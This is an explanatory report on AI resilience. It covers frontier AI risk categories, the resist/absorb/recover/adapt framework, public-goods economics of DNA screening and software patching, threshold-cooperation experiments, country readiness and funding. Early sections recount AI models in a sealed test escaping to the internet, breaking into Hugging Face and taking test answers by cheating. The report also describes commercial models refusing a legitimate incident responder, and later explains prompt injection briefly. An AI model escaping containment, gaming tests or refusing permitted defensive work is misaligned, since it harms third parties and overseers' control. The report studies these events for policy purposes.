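# Global cooperation on AI resilience and its role in managing frontier AI risks

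## What is AI resilience?

AI resilience is the ability of societies to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to harm from advanced artificial intelligence, whether people use an AI system to cause it or the system causes it without anyone intending it. Measures that build resilience include secure software, offline backups, medical stockpiles, insurance and public education. Most of them change the world around an AI system rather than the system itself. Researchers, governments and AI companies took up the idea in the mid-2020s, as they came to expect that some dangerous systems would get past their developers' safeguards. Cyberattacks and disease outbreaks cross borders, so much of the work requires countries to cooperate.

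### Frontier AI and its risks

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A general-purpose system can do many kinds of task, such as writing software, summarising a scientific paper and operating a computer. World leaders at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, in England, asked for a shared scientific survey of what such systems can do and what dangers they bring. The survey's second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), has an advisory panel of nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. The report sorts the risks into three groups.

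The first type of risk is malicious use, or misuse, such as a novice getting expert-level laboratory instructions for a biological weapon from a chatbot. Several developers released new models in 2025 with extra safeguards because they could not rule this out in their own tests.

Malfunctions are harms that nobody intended. For example, OpenAI (2026) reported that in July 2026 it was testing the hacking ability of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype, in an environment that was supposed to be sealed off. The models found a way out to the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and took the test answers from its database.

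The extreme form of malfunction is loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct it. Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that AI systems then lacked the capabilities for this. *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that outside experts disagreed about whether the July breach changed that. Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity, said the agent had done what its testers asked, by cheating. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought "rogue" a fair word for behaviour so far from what the company intended, though he saw no sign of malicious goals. The models did act outside human direction, which fits the first part of the definition, but people stopped them: Hugging Face's staff shut down the intrusion, and OpenAI deactivated the prototype.

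Systemic risks, the third group, arise when many people and firms use AI, even if each system works as designed. The clearest example is the effect on jobs. Bengio and colleagues found no effect on overall employment, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as writing.

### Resist, absorb, recover, adapt

Bengio and colleagues define a society as resilient if its systems can "resist, absorb, recover from, and adapt to shocks and harms" linked to general-purpose AI. The four verbs follow the course of a shock, from before it happens to after. The table gives some of the measures Bengio and colleagues list for two kinds of threat.

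| Function | Purpose | Against AI-assisted cyberattacks | Against AI-generated fakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resist | Make a shock less likely or less severe before it comes | A second proof of identity at login; regular searches for weaknesses | Media literacy; disclosure of synthetic content |
| Absorb | Keep critical functions going during the shock | Networks divided into sections; automatic shutdown of infected systems while backups carry essential work | Real-time detection and labelling |
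| Recover | Restore normal working | Rebuilding from offline backups, without paying a ransom | Corrections and notices to the people affected |
| Adapt | Change the system so that the next shock does less harm | Incentives for better security; incident reporting | Legal liability for undisclosed fakes |

The Hugging Face breach shows how the functions work together within a single company. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) five days before OpenAI named its own models as the source, so the company described its defense without yet knowing the attacker's identity.

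Resistance failed when the intruder got in through flaws in the system that processes datasets, collected credentials and spread into several internal clusters of machines over a weekend. If someone had found and fixed those flaws beforehand, the attack would have achieved little.

Absorption worked in part. Hugging Face's monitoring software, which uses a language model to separate real warnings from daily noise, flagged the intrusion, but only after the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no tampering with its public models, datasets or software packages. Other developers build on all of these, and a corrupted package could have spread the attack to them. Stricter separation between the internal clusters might have confined the intruder to the first one.

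To recover, the staff rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the stolen credentials. They first had to review a log of more than 17,000 events to work out what the intruder had touched. AI agents did this in hours, when people would usually have needed days. The team tried commercial models first, but these refused because their safety filters could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. The team then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

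Adaptation began at once. Hugging Face tightened its controls and changed its alerts so that a serious warning now reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. It also advised other defenders to vet a capable model and have it ready on their own machines before an attack. OpenAI's models had escaped through a previously unknown software flaw, which the company reported to the software's maker. These last two steps extend beyond the companies involved and begin to build the resilience of society as well as of individual firms.

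Bengio and colleagues point out that one measure can serve several functions. For example, Hugging Face learned from the reconstructed log both what to repair and what to change.

### How resilience differs from prevention

Prevention covers the measures that stop a dangerous capability from being built, released or misused. Much of it happens inside AI companies. Developers use model-level safeguards, which include training models to refuse harmful requests and filtering their inputs and outputs. They also manage risk by testing new models for dangerous abilities, working out how someone might misuse them, and setting conditions for release. In 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, 12 companies published or updated their plans for managing risk as their models grow more capable.

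*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes adaptation from other interventions using a chain of five steps: someone develops a capability, it spreads to users, someone uses it dangerously, a first harm follows, and the harm leads to wider damage. "Capability-modifying" interventions act on the first two steps, while "adaptation" acts on the last three. Adaptation reduces the expected damage without changing which capabilities exist or how far they have spread.

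Their example is a criminal who uses a model to write deceptive emails, each tailored to one employee of an arms manufacturer. The company can make the attempt harder by keeping its employees' names and contact details private (avoidance). It can train staff to spot such emails and let very few people open the most sensitive files, so that the attempt fails (defence). It can also plant false documents on its servers, so that what the criminal steals is worth less to a buyer (remedy). The company can do all of this without knowing which model the criminal used or asking the model's developer for anything.

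The earliest resilience measures overlap with prevention. Bengio and colleagues list synthesis screening (checking orders for synthetic DNA and the customers who place them) as a way to resist biological attacks. Refusing an order prevents misuse without changing any AI model, and it works just as well against a customer who never used one.

Bernardi and colleagues give three reasons not to put all the effort into the model itself. The first is that the cost of training a model to a given level of capability falls over time. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model of 2020, took at least $4.6 million of computing; two years later, another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models with more computing power than GPT-3. Rules that apply above a fixed level of capability would therefore have to cover more and more small developers, and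 eventually perhaps private citizens.

Some developers also release models without safeguards. A small team with access to a model's parameters can remove them cheaply, and the owner loses all control of a model that is stolen or leaked. Bernardi and colleagues' last reason is that safeguards block legitimate uses along with harmful ones. A model that refuses to discuss virology hinders medical students as well as bioterrorists. Hugging Face had the same problem with commercial models in cybersecurity two years later.

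Bernardi and colleagues concede that the argument about cost has a limit. Rules that cover only the most capable systems at a given moment may stay workable for longer than rules that cover all systems above a fixed level, because few companies can afford to build at the frontier. Such rules could delay a dangerous capability from becoming widely available, but they would not stop older capabilities from spreading, so Bernardi and colleagues want adaptation alongside them.

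The case for having both kinds of measure rests on defence in depth, a strategy of using several independent safeguards so that if one fails, others still work. The benefit depends more on the safeguards' independence than on their number. If three safeguards each miss one attack in ten and their failures are unrelated, only one attack in a thousand gets past all three. If they all share the same weakness, close to one in ten may get through.

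The layers of protection in OpenAI's test were less independent than they might have looked. The company had lowered the models' tendency to refuse and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking so that it could measure their full ability, which left the sealed environment and the monitoring. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June about agents moving through the network, and on-call staff decided that the test could go on. Hugging Face's defences did not depend on any of OpenAI's decisions. OpenAI's security team also noticed the later activity, but Hugging Face had already begun to contain it by the time the two companies spoke. One incident proves little about outer layers in general, and Bengio and colleagues call the evidence on resilience measures for AI sparse.

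### Where the idea came from

Ecologists used the term "resilience" before it entered AI policy. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) traces it to the ecologist C. S. Holling, who in 1973 asked whether a natural system can absorb change and keep the relationships between its parts when unexpected events keep happening. Social scientists then applied the question to human communities, studying how they cope immediately after a disaster, adapt with experience, and transform their institutions before the next one.

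Disaster researchers developed ways to measure these ideas, and *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon et al., 2025) applies their methods to AI. It assesses a country's vulnerability, coping capacity and adaptive capacity. Vulnerability is the set of background conditions that expose the country to harm, such as heavy reliance on digital services. Coping capacity is what it can call on immediately after harm occurs, such as emergency services. Adaptive capacity covers the policies that reduce risk over the longer term. A trial assessment of Australia found gaps, including in medical stockpiles, but nobody could judge whether the country was doing well enough because there was no agreed idea of what a resilient country looks like and there were no scores for other countries.

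Gandhi and colleagues also point to a tension within the concept of resilience between coping, which preserves a system as it was, and adapting, which may mean replacing it. A hospital that recovers from a cyberattack by restoring its old software from a backup is still vulnerable to the same attack.

Bernardi and colleagues' 2024 paper borrows the distinction between mitigation and adaptation from climate policy, where mitigation means cutting emissions and adaptation means living with the warming that still occurs. It treats adaptation as a cycle of spotting risks, choosing responses, carrying them out and checking the results, and defines resilience as a society's capacity to go through that cycle. The later *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines resilience more broadly, with adaptation as one of its four functions.

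AI companies then took up the term. In November 2025, OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) called for an "AI resilience ecosystem" modelled on cybersecurity. It argued that a whole field, with encryption, standards, monitoring and emergency response teams, had reduced the internet's risks to a level people could live with, and that no single company or policy had done so. In a speech at the India AI Impact Summit in Delhi on 19 February 2026, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Keynote-Sam Altman* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "AI resilience is a core safety strategy", but not the only one, and that the technical work of making systems safe must continue. His example was a biology model that anyone can download and that could help someone create a new pathogen. The Independent's *Sam Altman warns open-source AI could enable pathogens* reports that his proposed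 remedy was a "society-wide approach".

The companies' enthusiasm has drawn suspicion. Simons and colleagues warn that resilience could become an "empty buzzword", and note that technology firms have used it in publicity and in arguments against regulation. Talk of resilience can make a technology sound inevitable and leave the work of adjusting to people who had no say in it. The suspicion has some basis. In the same document, OpenAI called for a resilience ecosystem and for minimal new regulation of most AI at the capability levels of the time. But it also said that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without reliable means of controlling them, so it was not proposing resilience as a replacement for all prevention. Simons and colleagues would keep the concept and apply it to the companies, by assessing whether a firm that deploys AI agents makes it easier or harder for everyone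 else to withstand the agents' failures.

### Competing meanings

By the autumn of 2026, the term had spread well beyond safety research. *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* (Woollaston, 2026) gathered views from more than 50 experts, who could not fully agree on a definition. Backup specialists used it to mean restoring a system after an AI agent had deleted something, security teams to mean treating each agent as a new kind of identity on the network, and people in governance to mean having proof to show a regulator. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) is about power, water and other critical infrastructure that itself runs on AI, and *Human Resilience in the AI Era* (2025) is about how workers stay effective as AI changes their jobs.

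For policy, the most important difference is whether resilience includes the safety of the model itself. Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* sets out the four parts of the programme of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit linked to the company: biology, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and the effects of AI on young people. The analogy with electricity helps to explain the third. Electricity was made safe by building codes and independent testing bodies, but also by insulated wires and circuit breakers, and insulation is part of the product. By that reasoning, a safe model is part of resilience too. Bengio and colleagues treat resilience as measures around the model that complement its safeguards, though their list also includes outside audits before a model's release. The definition also affects any count of spending on resilience, and the Foundation's much-quoted $25 billion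 also covers research on curing disease.

The rest of this report uses "AI resilience" as Bengio and colleagues do, to mean the capacity of the society around the model. This can include children's wellbeing, for instance when a school prepares its pupils for harmful chatbots. Training a model to behave well, filtering its answers and restricting its release count as prevention, even when a funder lists them under resilience in its budget.

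## Why does one country's resilience depend on other countries, and who pays for it?

Both AI-related harm and protection against it cross borders. After OpenAI's models exploited a software flaw in the July 2026 breach, the company told the software's maker about it. A fix protects every organisation that installs it, including those in countries that had no part in finding the flaw. Economists call this kind of protection a public good because it benefits everyone, whether or not they paid for it. *Why Cooperate?* (Anomaly, 2009), a review of the economist Scott Barrett's book of the same name, gives the two usual conditions for a public good, which are that nobody can shut others out of the benefit and that one country's use of it leaves no less for the rest.

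Each country therefore has a reason to free ride, which means waiting for others to pay. National governments can overcome free riding at home with taxes and regulations. Barrett points out in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006) that no world government can do the same to countries. An international arrangement has to be self-enforcing, so each country must find it worthwhile to do what it agreed to do.

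### How countries' efforts combine

The harm from free riding depends on how separate efforts combine. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, noted that economists had traditionally added them up, and described two other rules. The smallest effort sets everyone's level of protection under the weakest-link rule, and the largest does under the best-shot rule.

Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates the rules with city walls. If safety depends on the overall strength of one wall, every builder's work adds to it. Varian calls this total effort, and Barrett calls it aggregate effort. If attackers can climb over at the lowest point, only the laziest builder's stretch matters. If the city has several walls and only the highest counts, one good builder can protect the city.

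Synthesis screening is close to a weakest-link good, because someone who wants the DNA of a dangerous virus needs only one company that will make it without checking. Software patching, or installing the repairs that software makers publish, is mostly an aggregate-effort good. Vaccines and the discovery of software flaws are best-shot goods, because one capable country can do the work and the others can use the result if that country shares it.

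Suppose that companies with 95% of the world's supply of synthetic DNA screen their orders, and that owners have patched 95% of a million machines against a certain flaw. Someone who chooses a supplier or a machine at random is equally likely to get past either defense. The order has a 5% chance of escaping screening, and the attack on the machine has a 5% chance of working.

An attacker who knows which suppliers don't screen orders can go straight to one and, barring other obstacles, get the DNA. The chance of success then rises from 5% to nearly 100%. Raising screening coverage to 99% doesn't lower that chance if the attacker can still find one of the remaining unscreened suppliers. An attacker who doesn't know which suppliers to use could keep ordering at random. At 95% coverage, fourteen random orders give a 51% chance that at least one escapes screening (1 − 0.95¹⁴), provided that no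 supplier that refuses an order calls the police.

The hacker also gains from knowing which machines are unpatched, but the gain is limited. A hacker who can attack 100,000 machines breaks into about 5,000 by picking at random, or all 50,000 unpatched machines by using a list of them. The other 950,000 are patched, so they are safe from this flaw whatever the hacker knows. Each further percentage point of patching protects another 10,000.

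Patching can also stop a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. If each infected machine would infect ten others in an unpatched network, it infects half a machine on average once 95% have the repair, and the outbreak dies out. (This assumes that the worm picks its targets at random.)

| | Synthesis screening | Software patching | A vaccine, or a flaw that one country finds |
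|---|---|---|---|
| Type of good | Weakest-link | Aggregate-effort | Best-shot |
| What 95% coverage buys against an attacker who knows the gaps | Delay and inconvenience | Safety for 95% of machines | Coverage matters only once the discovery exists |
| Who must take part | Every country that has suppliers | As many as possible, but no country has a veto | One capable country that is willing to share |

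Real measures are less clear-cut than this. The example treats all machines as equally important and unconnected, but the unpatched 5% might include the controls of a power grid. Inside a single network, patching comes closer to a weakest-link good, because one weak point can let an intruder into the rest, as it did at Hugging Face. Incomplete screening still helps, because a buyer who has to look for an obscure supplier may wait longer and pay more, and the police can watch five unscreened companies more closely than a hundred.

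Best-shot discoveries protect people only when combined with the other kinds of effort. A vaccine does little until many countries have vaccinated their people, and every country must take part to wipe out the disease. A published software fix can even leave some people worse off for a while, because attackers can study it to find the flaw and then target anyone slow to install it.

### Which countries have a reason to pay

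Varian's model shows who is likely to make the effort. Each participant *i* gains *v*ᵢ if the system holds and pays *c*ᵢ per unit of effort *x*ᵢ. The participant chooses the effort that maximizes *P*(*F*)*v*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ*x*ᵢ, where *P*(*F*) is the probability that the system holds and *F* is the total, smallest or largest effort, depending on the type of good.

In the total-effort case, the participant with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work and everyone else free rides. That result is extreme because the model is so simple, but in general a participant who does the work ignores what the others gain, and so does too little. In the weakest-link case, no one gains by free riding, because anyone who does less lowers the protection for everyone, including themselves. But no one gains by doing more than the least willing participant either, so the one with the lowest ratio of benefit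 to cost sets the level for all.

Hirshleifer likewise concluded that undersupply is milder under the weakest-link rule than when efforts add up, and worse under the best-shot rule. Harrison and Hirshleifer's laboratory tests in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* strongly supported this.

That is good news for screening only if the participants are alike. Varian finds that weakest-link effort settles at the level best for the group when participants are identical. If their costs differ, the system becomes less reliable as more of them join, because each newcomer might have the highest costs. A country with one small DNA supplier and hardly any inspectors is a high-cost participant. Other countries can't make up for its weak screening by checking their own orders twice, but they can pay for its inspectors. Anomaly, drawing on Barrett's book, likewise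 concludes that weakest-link goods give every nation a reason to support the development and stability of all the others.

Countries haven't always paid to help others, even when they had a reason to. Smallpox eradication depended on some countries that lacked the capacity to eliminate the disease on their own. The benefits to the world were more than 400 times the costs, but the money was hard to raise and the campaign very nearly failed.

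Treaties can make free riding on aggregate-effort goods more expensive. Anomaly recounts Barrett's comparison of two treaties. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, imposed trade sanctions on countries that stayed out once enough others had joined. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases bound only the 38 wealthiest countries, leaving more than 150 others free to benefit without contributing. Anomaly thinks the treaties' terms are only part of the explanation, because cheap substitutes existed for ozone-damaging chemicals but not for fossil fuels. Patching software is closer to the ozone case, since software makers usually give away their repairs and the owner's main burdens are staff time and interrupted service.

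In a statement from a 2024 meeting in Venice, a group of leading Chinese and Western AI scientists suggested a similar approach for AI, in which countries could make access to their markets conditional on compliance with global safety standards. Gardels reproduces the statement in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*.

Whether anyone supplies a best-shot good depends largely on whom the threat affects. Barrett observes that effective vaccines exist for diseases that occur worldwide but not for those that threaten only the poorest countries. Rich countries would gain nothing directly from the missing vaccines, and companies doubt that anyone would pay them for the research. Software may follow the same pattern. Many people have a reason to look for flaws in an operating system that runs on half the world's computers. Far fewer will examine the records system of a single country's rural clinics,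 though an AI agent could attack it just as easily.

It can also make sense to pay for more than one attempt at a best-shot good. If ten countries each have an independent 20% chance of developing a vaccine, the chance that at least one succeeds is 89%. Nine of them may feel afterwards that they wasted their money, which is one reason to agree beforehand on how to share the costs.

### When nobody knows where the danger begins

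Some dangers have a threshold beyond which the damage is sudden and severe. A well-known series of experiments tests whether groups can cooperate to avoid crossing such a threshold when they don't know exactly where it is. The experimenters had climate change in mind, although the first ones didn't mention it to their players.

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012), 400 students at the University of Magdeburg played a game in groups of ten. Each player had €11 to spend on poker chips, with the first ten costing 10 cents each and the next ten €1 each. Each also had €20 that they could lose but not spend. Every player received 5 cents for each chip the group bought, but lost €15 if the group bought fewer than 150. Before buying, the players proposed a group target and pledged to buy a number of chips, but neither was binding.

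When all ten players know that the threshold is 150 chips, each has a financial reason to buy an equal share of 15, which costs €6. If the other nine have done so, a player who buys none saves €6 but gives up 75 cents in payments and loses €15.

In another version, a computerised wheel set the threshold anywhere between 100 and 200 after the players had bought their chips, so each chip beyond the hundredth lowered the chance of the loss by one percentage point. That reduction was worth 15 cents to the buyer, on top of the usual 5 cents, but the group could get past 100 only by buying chips at €1 each. Because each of these chips was worth €2 to the ten players together, the group would do best to buy all 200, but a player acting alone had no reason to buy any at €1.

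The groups behaved much as this reasoning suggests. With a known threshold, 18 of 20 groups avoided the loss. Half of those 20 knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20, which made no significant difference. With an unknown threshold, 16 of 20 groups bought too few chips to have any chance of avoiding the loss. The other four had at most a 20% chance, and none of them avoided it when the wheel was spun. Average purchases fell from about 150 chips with a known threshold to fewer than 80 with an unknown one.

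When the threshold was unknown, players proposed higher targets but bought fewer chips. The proposed targets averaged about 166 chips, compared with 150 when the threshold was known. With a known threshold, 98% of players bought at least as many chips as they had pledged, but with an unknown one, about four in five bought fewer than they had pledged.

Later experiments tested how precisely a group needs to know the threshold. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg) varied the range of possible thresholds. According to a summary in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025), no group avoided the loss when the threshold could be anywhere from 140 to 160, but 40% of groups did when the range was 145 to 155.

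Hurlstone and colleagues then tried giving the information halfway through a ten-round game. A warning that put the threshold within 10% of its expected value raised contributions, though it didn't reliably prevent the loss. A warning that put it within 30% didn't raise contributions. *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, by Hurlstone, White and Newell, reports a later, larger experiment with 750 people. When reaching safety took half of the players' money on average, all groups that knew the threshold reached it, and 80% of those that didn't know it reached its expected value. When safety took three-quarters of their money, 64% of groups reached a known threshold and 28% reached the expected value of an unknown one.

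The collapse in the first experiment may also be partly due to its set-up. Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2024), in *One bad apple spoils the barrel?*, ran a similar game in Vienna with 580 students. In some groups, the players' combined chips counted, as before. In others, every player had to reach the threshold, which makes it a weakest-link game. The table shows the average chance of success after the players exchanged pledges.

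| | Known threshold | Narrow range | Wide range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efforts add up | 60% | 74% | 50% |
| Weakest link | 90% | 46% | 15% |

When the outcome depended on the sum of players' contributions, uncertainty made no significant difference, which contradicts Barrett and Dannenberg's result. Carlsson and colleagues can't fully explain the discrepancy. Their players mostly kept their pledges and had no practice rounds in which to see others let the group down. An expensive contribution also cost only 50 cents in their Vienna experiment, compared with €1 in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment in Magdeburg.

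Under the weakest-link rule, uncertainty made groups do far worse, although average contributions hardly changed. Only 5% of players gave nothing in the wide-range version, but one such player is enough to make a group of ten fail.

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) applies the threshold experiments to frontier AI. AI companies disagree about where unacceptable risk begins and can't see how the others would respond to a warning, so each invests too little in shared precautions. Mengesha writes that cooperation collapses when either the location or the consequences of the threshold are uncertain, but Barrett and Dannenberg found a collapse only when the location was uncertain. Their result suggests that governments can cooperate to avoid an AI disaster without first agreeing on how bad it would be.

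The game is a better comparison for limits on AI development than for most resilience measures. Nobody knows at what level of capability a loss of control would become likely, and experts disagreed on whether the July breach even counted as "rogue" behaviour. A company that stops short of an unknown threshold gives up a sure profit for a small reduction in a shared risk, much like a player who pays €1 for a chip worth 20 cents. Companies face a harder problem than the players, who knew that the threshold lay between 100 and 200.

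Most resilience measures don't depend on finding such a line. A hospital that patches its machines and keeps offline backups is better protected whatever anyone else does, so it has a selfish reason to act, and others benefit too.

The Vienna results are more relevant to screening, where governments partly control the uncertainty. They can decide what a DNA supplier has to check, whereas they can't choose where a climate threshold lies. If they agree on a precise minimum, each country knows its share, as the players did in the weakest-link groups that succeeded nine times out of ten. If they agree only on "appropriate measures", each has to guess what the others will regard as enough. Varian makes a similar point about the law. When a court sets a standard of due care and holds anyone who falls below it liable for the damage, everyone has the same level to aim at.

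Talking also helps. In the weakest-link game with a known threshold, 30% of the Vienna groups succeeded without pledges and 90% succeeded with them. Mengesha proposes a similar registry for AI, in which companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would state in advance what they would do in specific emergencies.

All of this evidence comes from experiments in which students and online volunteers played for small sums, usually with equal resources and no history of rivalry. The experiments show how incentives can make cooperation easier or harder, but we can't use them to estimate what share of governments would keep a promise about DNA screening.

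### How ready countries are

To find the weak links, countries need a way to measure readiness. The Societal Capacity Assessment Framework by Gandhi and colleagues suggests indicators for two threats. For cyberattacks, they include how quickly a country's organisations install patches, how many security specialists it has and how many it is training. For chemical and biological attacks, they include the state of the health system, the presence of extremist groups, medical stockpiles and whether buyers of synthetic DNA must use suppliers that screen orders. General measures such as income per person and tax revenue apply to both.

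Many of these indicators are indirect measures. Gandhi and colleagues suggest estimating the number of security specialists from the number of people who use GitHub, a website for sharing code, but that counts programmers of every kind. In their trial on Australia, they found a detailed international index of health security but no cybersecurity index detailed enough to use, and much of the data was out of date. There is also no agreed way to weigh the indicators against each other, and each assessment describes a single point in time.

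A national average suits some kinds of public good better than others. It works for patch adoption, where protection depends on combined effort, so a rise from 80% to 90% is real progress. For DNA screening, an average can hide the careless suppliers. A country where 95% of DNA orders go to careful suppliers would score well, but a list of the suppliers filling the other 5% would be far more useful to its neighbours. A country's own score is also a poor guide to its exposure to weak links abroad.

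The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) compares 24 countries on 22 indicators, using public information up to the end of August 2026. The conference is an international organisation based in Beijing, and a Cambridge researcher was one of the project's three leaders. About two-thirds of the countries had fairly stable arrangements for setting standards and for monitoring risks. About 40% had them for responding to and recovering from incidents, and only about a quarter had them for reporting incidents and near misses. Fewer than 30% had them for warning other countries and holding joint exercises.

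Some domestic gaps are just as wide. Only about a fifth of the countries had stable arrangements for controlling how AI systems are deployed and what they are permitted to do. More than half of the countries take part in international bodies or share testing methods, so these forms of cooperation have evidently been easier to establish than a routine for passing on warnings.

High-income countries scored clearly higher. Upper-middle-income countries scored about the same overall as the poorer group, but that group contained only three countries, too few to say much about the rest of the developing world. The indicators also record only whether arrangements exist, so a country can get credit for an emergency plan that nobody has tried. They cover AI governance in general, including model testing, so they don't measure resilience directly.

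### Where the money comes from

The largest sum publicly linked to AI resilience is the OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion, part of which is for medical research. The foundation has set no date for spending it beyond "the years ahead". According to Zaremba, it expected to invest more than $1 billion within a year across several programmes. By mid-2026 it was finalising its first resilience grants, worth more than $130 million in total, or about half a per cent of the $25 billion. Some of this money may also go to prevention, through the programme's work on model safety.

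The foundation's plans address some of the problems of public goods. In cybersecurity, it intends to focus on important organisations that can't afford the defences large companies have. In biology, it favours measures such as protective equipment and cleaner indoor air, which work against any pathogen, so nobody has to predict which one an attacker will choose.

Government research grants are much smaller. The UK AI Security Institute, a state-backed body that tests advanced AI models, has offered grants of up to £4 million in total for work in this area. That is less than one per cent of what the OpenAI Foundation expected to spend in a year on all its programmes. However, most government spending on resilience is outside research grants. National cybersecurity agencies, hospitals and vaccine stockpiles all protect people against AI-assisted attacks, but their budgets aren't labelled as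 AI spending. Any estimate of global spending on AI resilience therefore depends on how much of these budgets is counted.

The scientists who met in Venice called for independent funds for research on AI safety and on verification, meaning ways to check that others are keeping an agreement. They wanted these funds to grow until they equalled a third of spending on AI research and development. This target covers only part of the field, mostly prevention. If the OpenAI Foundation spent its entire $1 billion a year on this work, that would meet the target only if the world spent no more than $3 billion a year on AI research and development, and the leading AI companies spend far more than that.

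Private foundations can pay to fix weaknesses in another country's resilience without having to persuade voters at home. But foundations can also change their priorities, and much of the cost of resilience is wages and maintenance, which have to be paid every year. Mengesha warns that monitoring systems without steady funding become occasional check-ins that give no early warning. Similarly, a five-year grant for a national response team is of limited use if nobody has agreed to fund the team after the grant ends.

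### What poorer countries would need

According to the weakest-link argument, every country has a stake in poorer countries' ability to defend themselves, and the first help those countries need is security staff. During an attack, someone has to notice the warning, decide which machines to disconnect and know whom to call abroad. Software can speed up each step, but a ministry without a security team has nobody to install it. Between attacks, the same staff would patch systems, which also lowers the risk for other countries.

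Staff then need tools they can use and keep up to date. The World Internet Conference recommends that countries with more capacity share their testing tools, standard methods and published case studies, and stresses that recipients must be able to maintain what they get. Its proposals tend to focus on testing AI models. Most countries don't develop frontier models and would probably benefit more from tools for finding and repairing flaws in the software of hospitals, banks and water companies.

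The newest defensive tools run on AI, so using them takes computing power. Hugging Face could fall back on an open-weight model in July because it had machines able to run one. A hospital or a small country's response team may have no such machines. It could rent them, but it would have to arrange this beforehand and be sure the service would still be available during an attack that hit many customers at once. A regional centre shared by several countries would cost less than one in each country, but they would have to agree on whose emergency comes first.

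For biological threats, countries need more familiar things: laboratories that can identify an unusual infection, trained health workers, and officials who can inspect a DNA supplier if the country has one. Most of these would be worth having even without AI, so they are easier to justify to a government with more urgent problems than an engineered pandemic.

Poorer countries also need a part in writing the rules. The International Task Force on Global Public Goods found that most developing countries lacked the capacity to take part in negotiations on global public goods or to carry out what others had agreed, and described them as "more takers than makers" of the global agenda. This is unfair, and for a weakest-link good it is also a practical problem. If the countries with the fewest inspectors have no say in a screening standard, the negotiators may settle on one that those countries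 cannot enforce, and an attacker can then order from a supplier in one of them.

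## What would cooperation against AI-assisted cyberattacks involve?

Countries cooperate against cyberattacks mostly by sharing details of software flaws, their fixes, and warnings about break-ins before attackers can use the information. Security professionals follow a routine called coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw reports it privately to those who can fix it before making it public. They developed this routine when finding a serious flaw usually took a skilled person a long time. AI systems have made finding flaws much faster, but people still have to agree on a fix and install it on millions of machines.

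### From discovery to recovery

Suppose an AI system in one country finds a flaw in a program that hospitals and banks use worldwide. The table shows what would have to cross a border at each step.

| Step | What has to cross a border | Who handles it now |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Access to AI models that can find flaws | AI companies, which choose their own users |
| Private disclosure | A report detailed enough to reproduce the flaw | The finder and the software's maintainers, sometimes with a national response team as go-between |
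| Patch | The repair, with early notice for those who must adapt it | Maintainers, distributors, hosting companies |
| Installation | A public warning that names the flaw and the affected versions | The CVE catalogue, national cyber agencies, the owner of each machine |
| Recovery | Signs of intrusion to look for, and help for overwhelmed teams | National response teams, often through FIRST |

A national response team receives reports of cyberattacks in its country, warns others and helps victims. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) connects hundreds of these teams and their counterparts in companies and universities, from more than 100 countries. FIRST can't give its members orders, but it helps them find each other and maintains a set of colour labels for how widely a recipient may share a message, from "red" (with nobody else) to "clear" (with anyone).

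The CVE catalogue (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) gives each publicly known flaw a number, so that a warning in Japan and a scanning tool in Brazil can identify it the same way. MITRE, an American non-profit, runs the catalogue under a US government contract, which came within a day of expiring in April 2025 before the government extended it. The US pays for most of a catalogue that the whole world uses, much as Varian's model of free riding would predict.

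The routine works less well for flaws in AI systems themselves. In a prompt injection, for example, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document, and an AI assistant that reads it follows them. Some of these attacks work on several companies' models, according to *Establishing the shared foundations for collective AI security*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site. Someone who finds one may therefore have to warn several competitors at once, and may find that none of them has a complete fix. The article proposes that the G7 and the OECD build better channels for sharing attack techniques and the defences against them.

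### How AI has changed the pace

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities from more than 100 contributors in 13 countries, reports that new AI models raised the number of flaws found in some critical software by over 1,000% (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). Each flaw needs a repair that doesn't break anything else.

Attackers have also become quicker to exploit flaws after they become public. According to *National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI* (Raieste, Grünberg and colleagues, 2026), the delay has fallen from months to days, and sometimes hours. The head of Estonia's national cyber security centre co-wrote the paper, and Estonia has defended itself against a much larger adversary since 2007. The paper accepts that some attacks will succeed and calls for each government to decide in advance which services must not fail.

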